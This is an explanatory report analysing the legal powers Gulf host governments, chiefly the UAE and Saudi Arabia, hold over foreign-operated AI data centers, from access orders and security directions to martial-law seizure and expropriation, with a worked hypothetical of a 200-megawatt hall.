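# Emergency, security and lawful-access powers of Gulf and other host governments over data centers

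## What can a government do to a data center on its territory?

A data center is subject to the law of the country where it stands. This follows from the territorial principle in international law, under which a state may regulate people and property inside its borders, including property that foreigners own. The host government can therefore demand information from the company that runs the data center, give it orders, stop its service and, under some laws, take possession of the site.

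The company's home government usually has a claim too. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own companies wherever they operate, so a US firm running servers in Abu Dhabi is subject to US law as well as the law of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, stress that neither claim amounts to control. Which government prevails depends on its power to enforce, whether the company cooperates, and existing international agreements. The host has a large advantage because its police can physically reach the machines.

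For most of cloud computing's history, a host government's powers over data centers mattered mainly to people worried about e-mail and customer records. They matter more widely now because US companies plan to put very large clusters of AI chips, and the AI models that run on them, in other countries. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, counts jurisdiction among the main risks. Host governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change their operations, and the laws of even close allies do not always fit US interests. Brookings has left mapping these powers country by country to later papers.

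### The projects in late 2026

Part of the pressure to build data centers abroad comes from inside the United States. In *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (Arab Gulf States Institute, 2026), Jesse Marks cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. He also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned projects. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are offering themselves as the alternative.

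The best-known Gulf project is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt data center cluster in Abu Dhabi. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw; a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. According to the Emirati announcement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 will build the cluster, and ChatGPT maker OpenAI and the US cloud company Oracle will operate it. The $30 billion cluster is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus. Its first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. On 17 November, a press-release wire story, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described them as "supposed to be live this year".

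The other four gigawatts are less certain. In March 2026, during the war that began in February, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE and a third in Bahrain. Emirati officials then began rethinking the campus, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of Reuters' sources expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. The first phase is expected to go ahead at its current site, near an air base that hosts US troops, with added protection against air attack. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

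Saudi Arabia's program is spread across several projects, with no single flagship, and runs through Humain, an AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. On the Red Sea coast, Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have started work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). In August, Humain enlarged another project from 50 to 250 megawatts (Asharq Al-Awsat, *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW*, 2026). In October, it sought bids for a site in Riyadh that would cost about $1 billion and could later double in size (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). A contractor has also won the infrastructure work for a 6-gigawatt campus (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026).

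The gigawatt figures are best read as ambitions. Humain is still arranging a stock-market listing and billions in outside capital, and Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, warns that it may struggle to secure customers. The commitments involving US companies are much smaller. One is an 84-megawatt expansion with the chip designer Nvidia, including 50 megawatts for a US customer not named in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). AWS has also promised 50 megawatts for Humain by 2028, alongside an AWS cloud region due to open in the kingdom in December 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028*.

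India's largest comparable site is Google's planned $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh. The plan includes three campuses, with the first phase due in 2028. A Google executive told Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*, that the hub will run Google's own products, including Search and YouTube, and serve outside cloud customers. AdaniConneX, an Indian developer, is building campuses of about 1 gigawatt there with Google, according to The New Indian Express' *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026) reports that residents who fear for the environment have resisted construction.

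Much of this capacity does not exist yet, so companies and governments can still negotiate the terms on which it will operate. Brookings argues from the US perspective that once the investments are made, reversing them may be very costly or impossible, and the host gains leverage it could use in a diplomatic dispute.

### Who owns which layer

An AI data center rarely has one owner. It can be divided into seven layers: the land, the building, the power supply, the chips, the operator, the tenant and the model weights. A government order usually applies to only some of these layers.

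In the Gulf, companies close to the state commonly own the land and the building. G42 is paying for the buildings of Stargate UAE, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The Saudi state owns Humain through its sovereign wealth fund. These governments may not need a legal order to get the landlord's cooperation. In India, by contrast, the developer is typically a private company, such as AdaniConneX, a joint venture between the Adani group and the US firm EdgeConneX, although state governments often allot the land.

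State-controlled utilities supply most of the electricity in both Gulf countries, and a mix of public and private companies supplies it in India. According to an estimate in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the Abu Dhabi campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Backup generators can bridge an outage, but no second supplier could step in for a customer of that size.

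Chip ownership varies more from deal to deal than ownership of the other layers. A local company may buy the chips and rent them out, the operator may bring its own, or a lender may hold title until it is paid. Google generally owns the servers in its halls. Unlike buildings, chips can also be carried away. Brookings notes that standalone Nvidia processors such as the H100 are small enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal.

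The operator is the company that runs the servers day to day. Its staff hold the administrator accounts, so it is the natural recipient of most government orders. Richardson and colleagues looked at 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18% of them, or 48% when projects were weighted by investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the weighted share was 56%. These figures are rough because the team stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals, and could not identify an operator for 53% of projects. Still, foreign operators subject to a host government's law seem to be common among the most expensive sites.

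An article in Lawfare on the security of shared data centers observes that US regulators lack jurisdiction overseas, whereas Richardson and colleagues see US operators as a source of legal leverage over foreign sites. Both can be right, because the US government can give orders to an American company working inside a building in Riyadh even though it cannot set the rules for entering that building.

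The tenant is the company that rents the computing capacity, such as an AI laboratory. Its most valuable property on the site is likely to be its model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Weights are stored as a computer file, so someone who copies them and can decrypt the copy can run the model elsewhere while the owner still has the original. A government could therefore obtain the weights without taking possession of anything, which it could not do with the other layers.

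### The ladder of powers

The table lists six of the legal powers governments can have over private facilities, from mildest to strongest. An emergency declaration is the formal act, such as a decree, that brings exceptional powers into force. The last column gives the usual pattern, but national laws depart from it, sometimes widely.

| Power | What the government does | What changes hands | Is an emergency declaration normally necessary? |
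|---|---|---|---|
| Access order | Demands data, interception or help in entering a system | Information | No. Ordinary criminal or security law is enough |
| Security direction | Gives the operator a binding instruction on national-security grounds | A particular decision; the operator still runs the site | Usually not |
| Suspension of service | Makes the operator, a network carrier or a utility stop | Nothing, but the tenant loses the use of the machines | Often not. License terms or public-safety grounds may be enough |
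| Requisition | Takes possession or use of property for a time, usually with compensation | Possession and use; ownership stays where it was | Often yes: war, disaster or mobilization |
| Management takeover | Runs the service itself or appoints someone to run it | Day-to-day control | It varies. Some laws require an emergency, others only a failure by the operator |
| Expropriation | Takes ownership permanently | Ownership | No. The usual tests are a public purpose, a formal decision and compensation |

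The ranking is based on how much legal control the owner or operator loses. A ranking by harm to the tenant could be different. If an access order gives officials a readable copy of a model's weights, the harm is irreversible, whereas a six-week requisition may do little more than delay the tenant's work.

Access orders are the most routine of these powers. Depending on the country, a court, prosecutor or security agency orders the operator to hand over specified records or help officials intercept traffic. Many laws also forbid the operator to tell its customer. A security direction goes further because it changes what the operator does. The operator might have to disconnect a customer, remove a supplier's equipment or keep running a service it would prefer to shut down. If directions become detailed enough, the operator manages the site in name only. This still differs legally from a management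 takeover, because the operator's own staff carry out the instructions and hold the passwords.

To suspend a data center's operations, a government can suspend the operator's license, have carriers cut the network links, or have the utility cut the power. The last two require neither the operator's cooperation nor officials on the premises.

Requisition applies to property, while a management takeover puts a state appointee in charge of a running operation. Requisition powers developed to supply armies and relief agencies with things such as trucks, ships and buildings. Whether an older statute covers servers, or the right to use computing capacity, may depend on a word such as "movables" or "services". In a takeover, the appointee needs working accounts, software and people who know the system. A government that requisitions a data hall without these may be unable to do much with the chips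 inside.

Expropriation is the most severe of these powers, but it often falls under ordinary law because governments use the same power to acquire land for roads. Emergency declarations matter most for the powers of intermediate severity. They can allow requisition, shorten procedures and limit appeals. Most access orders and many security directions are issued under ordinary law, so a tenant that relied on an emergency declaration as its warning would miss them.

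Where the state owns or controls a data center's landlord, officials can also act as shareholders, which requires no public-law power. They can ask the company to let them into the building or to decline to renew the data center's lease.

### Two kinds of license and a range of agreements

Two governments may issue licenses for the same data center. The host government issues the operating license, which permits a company to run a network, a cloud service or a data center. It typically requires the company to cooperate with the authorities or lose the license, so it tends to add to the host's powers. The country that supplies the chips, here mostly the United States, issues the export license, whose conditions can limit where the chips are located and who may use them. A US export rule of July 2026 bears on these limits. The export conditions bind companies, and if a company breaks them,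 the exporting government can penalize it or refuse further shipments.

Agreements between governments differ in how firmly they bind. Treaties bind most firmly. Some protect foreign investors against uncompensated expropriation, and others set out how one state asks another for evidence, which can give police an alternative to ordering a foreign operator to produce it. Many treaties contain a security exception, a clause that frees a state from a duty when it invokes its essential security interests. Memoranda of understanding and joint declarations are the weakest agreements, and may record intentions without creating any duty that a court or tribunal would enforce. An agreement's name is a poor guide to how firmly it binds. For instance, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the arrangement behind the Abu Dhabi campus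 as a "Government-to-Government technology framework", which does not settle whether it is binding.

### A hypothetical 200-megawatt hall

Suppose a local company with ties to the state owns a 200-megawatt data hall, the size of Stargate UAE's first installment. A US cloud company operates the servers, and a US AI laboratory rents the capacity and stores its model's encrypted weights there. Humain puts its own 84-megawatt expansion at about 27,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems use, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At the same ratio, the hall would hold roughly 64,000 GPUs.

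Who receives a government order would depend on its type. An access order or a security direction would normally go to the US operator, which has the accounts and probably the operating license. To cut the power, the government would only need to instruct the utility. If officials requisitioned the building, they would serve the papers on the local owner, and the operator's staff might not be told beforehand. The laboratory might receive nothing, because it may have no employees or license of its own in the country. It would depend on the operator to tell it about an access order, if the law allowed that.

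Either the local company or the operator could hold title to the chips. Title matters for compensation, because a foreign owner may have treaty rights against the host government that a local company lacks. It makes little difference to who can physically reach the chips, since they are in the data hall either way.

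## What may the UAE order, enter or take?

Under martial law, the UAE government could use almost every power on the ladder over a data center, short of permanent expropriation. In ordinary times its express powers are narrower and are spread across several statutes. One of them, a civil-defense power to borrow private property, appears to have lapsed in January 2026.

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, so both federal and emirate law apply at any site. Federal law covers defense, crime and telecommunications, while emirate law covers most questions about land. According to Clyde & Co's *New UAE Civil Code* (2026), emirate statutes still govern the ownership, possession and leasing of real estate after a new federal Civil Code took effect on 1 June 2026. A dispute over who may occupy Stargate UAE's buildings would therefore start from Abu Dhabi law, even if a federal body issued the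 order that led to it.

### Martial law

The widest powers come from the UAE government's *Federal Law No. (11) of 2009 Concerning Martial Laws* (2009). It lets an "Executive Authority", military or civil, temporarily suspend ordinary laws and govern by order. The Arabic original, *قانون اتحادي رقم (11) لسنة 2009 بشأن الأحكام العرفية* (2009), differs from the English translation in a few places that matter to owners, and it should prevail because Arabic is the official language. Jasim al Shamsey, a law dean quoted in The National's *Government joins ranks of nations with power to declare martial law*, said that no particular threat had led to the law.

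Article 2 sets four grounds:

- war, armed aggression or occupation that endangers public security in the country or part of it, or signs that war or aggression is coming
- turmoil at home or abroad that would probably spread into the country or gravely affect its security, economy and politics
- a public disaster or epidemic
- a wish to secure the armed forces, their supplies and their operations, inside or outside the country

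The Iranian strikes on AWS's data centers in March 2026 would fit the wording on armed aggression. The wording on the armed forces is looser because it doesn't require an attack, disaster or unrest in the UAE.

Under Article 3(1), the president proposes a declaration, and both the cabinet and the Supreme Council of the Federation must approve it. The council consists of the rulers of the seven emirates, as Afridi & Angell's *Legal Aspects of Doing Business in the Middle East* (2019) explains. Its substantive decisions need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so Abu Dhabi, which hosts the Stargate campus, could normally block a declaration. The decree then goes to the Federal National Council, an advisory assembly, at its next meeting, but the assembly has no power under this law to cancel it.

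The decree must state the reason, the start date, the area and the body that will act as Executive Authority. It can cover a single district, such as the land around an air base, and leave the rest of the country under ordinary law. The decree lasts six months or until the emergency ends, whichever comes first, but Article 3(4) allows renewal for similar terms by federal decree and sets no maximum number of renewals.

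Article 3(2) requires the private sector to carry out all of the Executive Authority's orders, with no exception for foreign companies. It refers to Article 5(4), which requires private persons to assist within the limits of their capabilities. An operator hosting an AI laboratory could therefore argue that it cannot produce readable model weights if it has never held the laboratory's decryption keys, though it could still hand over the encrypted files.

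Ordinary legislation offers little protection in the meantime, because Article 3(3) lets the Executive Authority suspend any law or regulation and the work of federal and local civil bodies. The only express exception protects the Federal National Council's meetings and its members' immunity.

Article 4 then lists the measures available, by public declaration or written order. Six of them bear directly on a data center.

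| Article | Power | Possible use in a data center | Compensation in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(1) | Search people and places at any hour, free of ordinary procedure | Officials enter the hall without a warrant | None |
| 4(5) | Censor mail, telephone, internet and intranet communications | Officials filter or block traffic, and perhaps read it | None |
| 4(10) | Evacuate or isolate an area | Staff lose access to the site | None |
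| 4(11) | Temporarily seize any means of transport, facility, company, store, building or movable item | Officials take the hall, the chips or the local operating company | Yes, for owners |
| 4(12) | Forbid people to do certain things, or assign them tasks | Engineers keep the servers running for the state | Yes |
| 4(13) | Impose any other measure that the Executive Authority thinks appropriate for public security and order | Officials demand priority for their own computing jobs | None |

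The Arabic word translated as "censorship" in Article 4(5), *riqaba*, can also mean monitoring, so the power may extend to interception. The mention of intranets suggests that the power covers traffic inside private networks as well as on the public internet.

The seizure power is broader in Arabic than in the English translation, because it applies to *aqar*, immovable property including land, rather than only to a "building". The Arabic is also more favorable to owners, since it requires compensation that is *adil*, meaning fair or just, rather than merely "appropriate". The reference to movable items clearly covers servers and chips, which an older requisition statute might have left open. It fits model weights less well. Officials could seize the drives that hold them, but if they copied the files under their search powers and left the drives in place, the text would give the owner no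 clear claim to payment.

The catch-all in Article 4(13) creates a similar problem. If the Executive Authority left the operator in charge but demanded half of the cluster's computing time, the operator could call this a partial seizure or assigned work and claim compensation either way. The government could call it a public-security measure, for which the law provides no payment, and the text does not settle which description is correct.

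No article mentions appointing a manager, but the Executive Authority could achieve much the same result by combining its powers. It could seize the operating company under Article 4(11), assign tasks to its staff under Article 4(12) and rely on the general duty to obey. This would give it the staff as well as the chips, which requisition alone would not. But engineers working remotely from the United States would be out of physical reach, and the operator could in principle revoke local accounts before the order arrived.

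Anyone who disobeys an order faces the penalty it sets, which can be up to two years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 dirhams, about $27,000 (Article 21). If the order sets no penalty, the maximums are six months and 50,000 dirhams (Article 22). The fines are trivial for a cloud company, but prison is a serious threat to its local staff, particularly as Article 9 allows immediate arrest for violating instructions and Article 10 allows up to fifteen days' detention before a detainee must appear before a martial court.

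The UAE government's amendment, *مرسوم بقانون اتحادي رقم (5) لسنة 2015* (2015), replaced Articles 1, 3, 6 and 14 but did not change the list of measures. Article 23 preserves any wartime rights a military commander has in an area of operations, so the list may not be complete for a site near the fighting.

### Mobilization and civil defense

Mobilization gives the state a separate way to take private property. The opening citations of the UAE government's *Federal Law No. (6) of 2014 Concerning the National and Reserve Service* (2014) list the General Mobilization Law as Federal Decree-Law 3 of 2009. Searches in English and Arabic found no copy of the law's text. The fullest account is a press report from the time of its passage, The National's *If the UAE came under attack*, which describes a 39-article bill. The bill would have allowed the state to confiscate transport, properties and factories,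 subject to "fair compensation". The triggers included a direct attack, internal unrest, and international security developments that directly affected the country.

According to the same report, citizens of countries named by the national security council, presumably as aggressors, could face house arrest and have their financial assets frozen. The martial law does not expressly grant this power over foreigners. The report does not make clear whether "properties" would include servers, or who would set the compensation.

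The National Service Law defines general mobilization as preparing the armed forces and all the state's resources to move from peace to war, in response to an existing or potential danger. Article 22 lists mobilization and martial law as separate reasons to call up reservists, which suggests that the government can mobilize without declaring martial law. Article 23 obliges private employers to release reservists, so a call-up could also reduce a data center's Emirati workforce.

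Until the end of 2025, the government had a much easier way to take temporary use of a site. Article 5(2) of the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (35) of 2024* (2024) let the chairman of the National Emergency, Crisis and Disaster Management Authority (NCEMA) authorize the temporary use of real estate, movable property, transport "and other things" without the agreement of the cabinet or the seven rulers. He could act only in response to an emergency, a disaster or a "risk", which the decree-law defined to include a serious event that was likely but had not yet happened. The use had to be necessary for civil-defense work, and the state owed fair compensation.

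Article 6(6) also allowed the NCEMA chairman, in a disaster, to oblige certain entities and skilled workers to keep staff present and maintain regular work. This power looks well suited to digital infrastructure. It is doubtful how far any of these powers applied in Abu Dhabi, because the decree-law defined civil-defense measures as those taken in emirates with no competent authority of their own, and Abu Dhabi has one.

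On 1 January 2026, about two months before the war with Iran began, the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (8) of 2025* (2025) repealed the whole earlier decree-law and transferred civil defense to a new Federal Authority for Ambulance and Civil Defense. The replacement contains no clause on the use of private property.

The power in Article 5(2) probably lapsed. It could be argued that it survived, because Article 2(3) of the 2025 decree-law gives the new authority all the competences of the old Civil Defense Authority, and Article 19(2) keeps compatible older regulations and resolutions in force until new ones replace them. But the power belonged to the chairman of NCEMA, so a transfer of the Civil Defense Authority's competences would not obviously include it. A similar power could still exist in NCEMA's founding statute, Federal Decree-Law 2 of 2011, or in emirate law, which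 Article 17 of the 2025 decree-law leaves intact.

Under Article 7(1) of the newer text, private institutions that assist with ambulance or civil-defense measures must give the civil-defense authority any information it requests relating to civil defense. Previously, only government bodies had this duty. A data center with its own emergency team or a joint evacuation plan might qualify. The duty could cover floor plans, fuel stocks and backup power, but is unlikely to cover a customer's files.

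### The telecommunications law

Outside an emergency, the most likely legal basis for a security direction is the UAE's *Federal Decree-Law No. (3) of 2003 Regulating Telecommunications*. Article 3(3) allows a High Committee to issue general directives and instructions to the sector in the interest of national security or international relations. Article 10 gives the board of the telecommunications regulator almost the same power, with cabinet approval. The consolidated text contains both provisions, and it is hard to tell how the two bodies divide the work.

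The word "general" is a partial limit, because it fits a rule that all licensees must keep certain logs better than an order to disconnect one customer. But Article 80 changed the founding law of Etisalat, the national carrier, to make the company follow specific directives as well as general ones. The government might therefore find it simpler to cut a data center's network links by instructing the carrier than by instructing the data center.

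The regulator can also suspend or cancel a company's license. In 2010, it threatened to suspend BlackBerry's services over encrypted messages that officials could not monitor. Administrative fines on licensees can reach 10 million dirhams (about $2.7 million) for each violation. Article 74(2) punishes anyone who refuses to let officials enter premises or inspect telecommunications equipment in accordance with the law and its regulations.

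Article 76, on confiscation, is the harshest provision for an owner. It covers wire and wireless equipment and "other devices or hardware" used in breach of the decree-law or of instructions issued under it. If an operator kept using a machine against a valid national-security instruction, the state could take it permanently without compensation. Under the same article, "the Court" may also order destruction, which implies that a judge orders the confiscation too. An operator that complies is not exposed to confiscation under Article 76. The decree-law does not expressly allow the state to take over a network or run it in the operator's place.

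All this assumes that the decree-law applies to data centers, which is uncertain for many AI sites. Article 31 requires a license for "regulated activities", which under Article 1 include operating a public telecommunications network and providing telecommunications services to subscribers. A data center that rents processors to one AI laboratory does neither in any ordinary sense. The list of telecommunications services includes data transmission and internet services, but not computing. A public cloud that sells network connections along with its servers would be closer to a regulated activity.

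Such a hall does not fit neatly into the alternative category, a private network, either. Article 1 defines a private network as one that serves a single entity or a group under single ownership, but the landlord, operator and tenant of the hypothetical 200-megawatt hall have different owners. An official who wanted to bring the site within the law could also point to an oddly broad item on the list of services, signals used to operate and control machinery, since that is roughly how engineers administer servers remotely.

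On the present wording, an AI hall with no public subscribers seems to fall outside the license requirement, but three things limit the value of this gap to an operator. Article 42 requires the regulator's permission to use telecommunications equipment or link it to any network, so the hall's switches and routers probably need approval even if the operator needs no license. The hall also depends on a licensed carrier for its outside connections. Finally, Article 1 lets the High Committee add activities to the regulated list, so the government could add data centers without a new statute.

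### Access orders and the financial free zones

Access orders usually come from criminal investigations, and a data center is subject to these even without a telecommunications license. Under the Criminal Procedure Law (Federal Decree-Law 38 of 2022), the Public Prosecution leads investigations and can order searches, seize evidence and require people to produce relevant items.

Article 72 bis (2) of the telecommunications law makes it a crime to eavesdrop on phone calls without prior permission from the "competent judicial authorities". This protection is weaker than it may sound to an American reader, because prosecutors belong to the judicial authority in the UAE and the permission therefore need not come from an independent judge. The article also covers only phone calls. Article 72(2) punishes the illegal copying or disclosure of any telecommunications content, but copying under a valid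 order would presumably be legal.

The cybercrime law, Federal Decree-Law 34 of 2021, matters mainly because it widens the range of conduct that can start an investigation. It covers online rumors as well as hacking, and courts can confiscate devices used in an offense. If a tenant's chatbot produced unlawful content, prosecutors might want the chatbot's logs from the operator, even if the operator was not a suspect.

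The State Security Agency's powers are harder to assess. The agency has its own statute, Federal Law 2 of 2003, which the National Service Law cites. The telecommunications law classes the State Security Forces as a government entity and gives them a seat on the committee that plans radio frequencies. But it contains no procedure for the agency's requests to operators, so operators cannot treat it as a complete list of the demands they might receive.

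Data-protection law does little to narrow these powers. The federal statute, Decree-Law 45 of 2021, excludes government data and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. It also protects only personal data, and model weights are mostly not personal data. A laboratory would have to rely on trade-secret law, contracts and encryption to protect its weights.

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) are financial free zones with their own commercial laws and courts. Companies often register there to use a system based on English common law. The zones are exempt only from federal civil and commercial law. Federal criminal law still applies, and the martial law and telecommunications statutes should too, since neither counts as civil or commercial law under the exemption. Both zones also have their own data-protection rules. DIFC's rules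 require a company to consider whether an authority's request for personal data is valid and proportionate before sharing anything, which gives the company grounds to question the request but no power to block it.

Even land inside a free zone can be expropriated. Dubai's Law 2 of 2022 on taking property for public use applies to free zones including DIFC, as TRENDS MENA's *Dubai enacts new law on seizure of property for public use* reports, and owners are to receive full and fair compensation. The location of the machines also matters more than the company's registered address. ADGM occupies two islands in the city of Abu Dhabi. If a company registered there ran servers elsewhere in the emirate, ADGM law would still govern its internal affairs, but the ordinary law of the site would apply to the building.

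### What ownership adds

Many of these statutory questions could matter little in practice if the state or people close to it own the landlord, as at Stargate UAE. Officials who wanted an inspection, a delay or a change of tenant could ask the landlord before drafting an order. This is an inference from the ownership structure, and no known episode at the campus confirms it.

Article 26 of the telecommunications law formalizes part of the government's control as a shareholder. It makes the Emirates Investment Authority, a federal sovereign wealth fund, the government's representative in telecommunications companies in which it has a share. The fund exercises the shareholder's powers unless a company's own rules provide otherwise. The government can therefore influence a carrier as regulator or as shareholder, but it must stay within the regulator's legal powers only when it acts as regulator.

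Article 1 of the same law excludes commercial companies from its definition of government entities, even when the government owns them. A demand from a state-owned landlord is therefore a commercial act on its face. The operator would have no public decision to challenge and no compensation clause to rely on, but its contract might protect it better than either would. If the landlord locked it out in breach of the lease, the operator could bring an ordinary damages claim, possibly before arbitrators abroad, without any argument over emergency powers.

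The lease therefore deserves as much attention as the statutes. Clauses on inspection, shared control rooms, power reductions and renewal could give a state-linked landlord much of what a security direction would achieve. They would not let the landlord read a tenant's encrypted data, which requires the operator's accounts or the tenant's keys.

### Review and compensation for the 200-megawatt hall

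If the government did use its public powers over the hypothetical hall, the remedies would depend heavily on which power it chose.

| Power | What the affected party may claim | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure under martial law | Fair compensation, for owners | No body, formula or deadline in the law |
| Assigned work under martial law | Appropriate compensation or pay | No body, formula or deadline in the law |
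| Taking under the mobilization law | "Fair compensation", according to The National | Unknown without the statute's text |
| Damage from civil-defense drills or operations, since 2026 | Fair compensation, claimed within 60 days of the damage | An expert committee, within 60 days; then a grievance to the authority's chairman within 30 days |
| Confiscation under the telecommunications law | Nothing | Apparently a court |

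The most serious case is a seizure of the hall under Article 4(11). The local company owns the building and can claim compensation for it, and the US operator can claim for any chips it owns. The AI laboratory has only a contract to use the machines, so on a literal reading the compensation clause does not cover it, although it may lose the most.

It is unclear how much the owners would receive, because "fair" could mean several things. If the hall's roughly 64,000 GPUs would have rented for an illustrative $2 an hour each, six months of lost rent would be about $560 million. Compensation based on physical wear, or on the rental value of an empty building, would be a small fraction of that. Advanced chips also lose value quickly, so an owner who got a cluster back after several renewals of martial law might find that few customers wanted it.

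The martial courts could not hear the claim because Article 15 excludes civil claims. Article 16 bars appeals from their criminal judgments. Article 14 provides for a judge to check procedures and examine grievances, but he gives an opinion to the Executive Authority, which ordered the seizure.

The remaining route is the ordinary federal courts, to which the constitution assigns disputes between the federation and private parties. The martial-law statute does not expressly bar compensation claims there, and the owner would also have a constitutional argument. The constitution allows the state to deprive someone of private property only for the public benefit, under the law and for just compensation. It also allows its own provisions to be suspended while martial law is in force, within limits set by that statute. Since Article 4(11) preserves the right to compensation, an owner could argue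 that this part of the constitutional guarantee survives.

The owner's claim for compensation seems stronger than an attempt to stop the seizure. Courts in Arab legal systems commonly decline to review "acts of sovereignty", and declaring martial law is a standard example. But a judge could decide how much the owner is owed for six months' use of a building without reviewing the declaration. The owner might still have to wait until martial law ended, since the Executive Authority could suspend the relevant procedures until then.

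A seizure would also raise questions under the contract between the operator and the laboratory. If UAE law governs the contract, the new Civil Code applies to many of them, and Chambers and Partners' *UAE Civil Transactions Law* lists hardship, force majeure and the assessment of compensation among the Code's main practical changes. Seizure by the state is a classic case of force majeure, an event outside a party's control that excuses performance, so the operator would probably owe the laboratory no computing time while officials held the hall. The terms they had negotiated would determine whether the laboratory could recover prepaid fees or insist on replacement capacity in another country.

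## What may Saudi Arabia order, enter or take?

The Saudi king can declare an emergency alone, whereas declaring martial law in the UAE takes the votes of at least five of the seven rulers. He can also order urgent measures without declaring an emergency. Saudi officials have broad everyday powers to demand data from a data center, inspect it and suspend its service. The statutes on telecommunications and expropriation do not expressly allow officials to requisition chips, but the king could give them that power himself.

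### The king's emergency powers

Saudi Arabia's *Basic Law of Governance* (1992) works as a constitution, although under Article 1 the constitution is formally the Quran and the example of the Prophet. Under Article 18, the state may deprive someone of private property only "for the public interest" and must pay fair compensation. The article is not limited to citizens or to land, so a US company could invoke it for its servers. In the English translation, Article 19 prohibits "public expropriation" and requires a court order for "private expropriation". Since Article 18 allows takings with compensation, Article 19 probably concerns confiscation as a punishment.

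Article 61 lets the king declare a state of emergency, general mobilization or war. It sets no grounds, approval procedure or end date, and leaves the details to other legislation. Article 62 lets him take "urgent measures" without first making a declaration if there is a threat to the kingdom's safety or territory, to the security and interests of its people, or to the working of state institutions. The article does not list the measures or set a time limit. The king must act "pursuant to the Law" only if he wants the measures to be permanent.

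Strikes like those on AWS's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain would easily meet this test. A cyberattack that took ministries offline might also meet it, and so might a foreign operator's decision to withdraw computing capacity that those ministries relied on.

Under Article 82, the king may suspend provisions of the Basic Law only temporarily, and only during a war or a declared emergency. If he took a data hall under Article 62 without a declaration, Article 18 would remain in force and the state would owe the owner fair compensation. After a declaration, he could suspend Article 18, so an owner might have a better claim in an undeclared crisis than in a declared one. The owner could still argue that Islamic law independently protects property, because Article 82 leaves the supremacy of Islamic law intact and Article 48 requires the courts to apply it. The UAE's martial law, by contrast,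 expressly preserves compensation for seized property.

### Royal orders, decrees and ordinary regulations

Under Article 70, the king issues and amends Saudi laws by royal decree. A decree normally approves a text that the cabinet and the Shura Council, an appointed advisory assembly, have already considered. The king can issue a royal order on his own, without either body considering it first. Cabinet resolutions rank below decrees and orders, followed by ministers' implementing regulations and regulators' decisions.

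The Basic Law is a royal order, and Article 83 lets the king amend it by issuing another. In September 2022, King Salman used a royal order to make Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman prime minister, as an exception to Article 56, under which the king presides over the cabinet. Since a royal order can set aside a constitutional provision, it can probably override a telecommunications regulation too.

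A missing clause in a sector law restrains the Saudi state less than it would restrain a government that depends on a separate legislature. Under such a government, a minister who finds no takeover power in the telecommunications statute must look for another law or wait for parliament to act. In Saudi Arabia, Article 44 makes the king the final authority over the judicial, executive and regulatory branches. He could create the power by decree, and under Article 71 the decree could take effect on the day it is published.

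Gaps in statutory powers still restrain officials who act without the king, because a court may annul a regulator's decision that exceeds its statute. An operator that receives an unusual instruction therefore has good reason to ask who signed it and what kind of legal instrument it is.

### Does the telecommunications law cover data centers?

Saudi Arabia's main sector statute is the *Law of Telecommunications and Information Technology* (2022). The Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers provides an official translation, but the Arabic text governs. The law took effect on 8 December 2022, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *An overview of Saudi Arabia’s new Telecommunications & Information Technology Law*.

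The law does not mention data centers or cloud services, but it defines information technology to include systems that process, store or analyze data, which fairly describes an AI data center. Article 5(1) requires a license mainly for public telecommunications. Article 5(2) allows the board of the regulator, now called the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), to require a license or registration for particular information-technology services.

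CST has since adopted rules for both. The official record dates CST's decision on the *Provision of Data Centers Services Regulation* (2023) to August 2023, and CST applied the rules to all data center service providers from 1 January 2024. Al Tamimi & Company's *Dawn of the Data Centres* explains that the rules bind anyone who owns or rents all or part of a data center in the kingdom and has direct or effective control over it. These companies must register at every stage of development. They must also renew each site's registration every three years and admit only authorized people, according to Pinsent Masons' *New regulations reflect Saudi Arabia’s push to build regional data centre hub*.

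An AI data hall would probably need to register in Saudi Arabia, even though it might not need a license in the UAE. A draft Global AI Hub Law would create special arrangements for some foreign-linked data centers.

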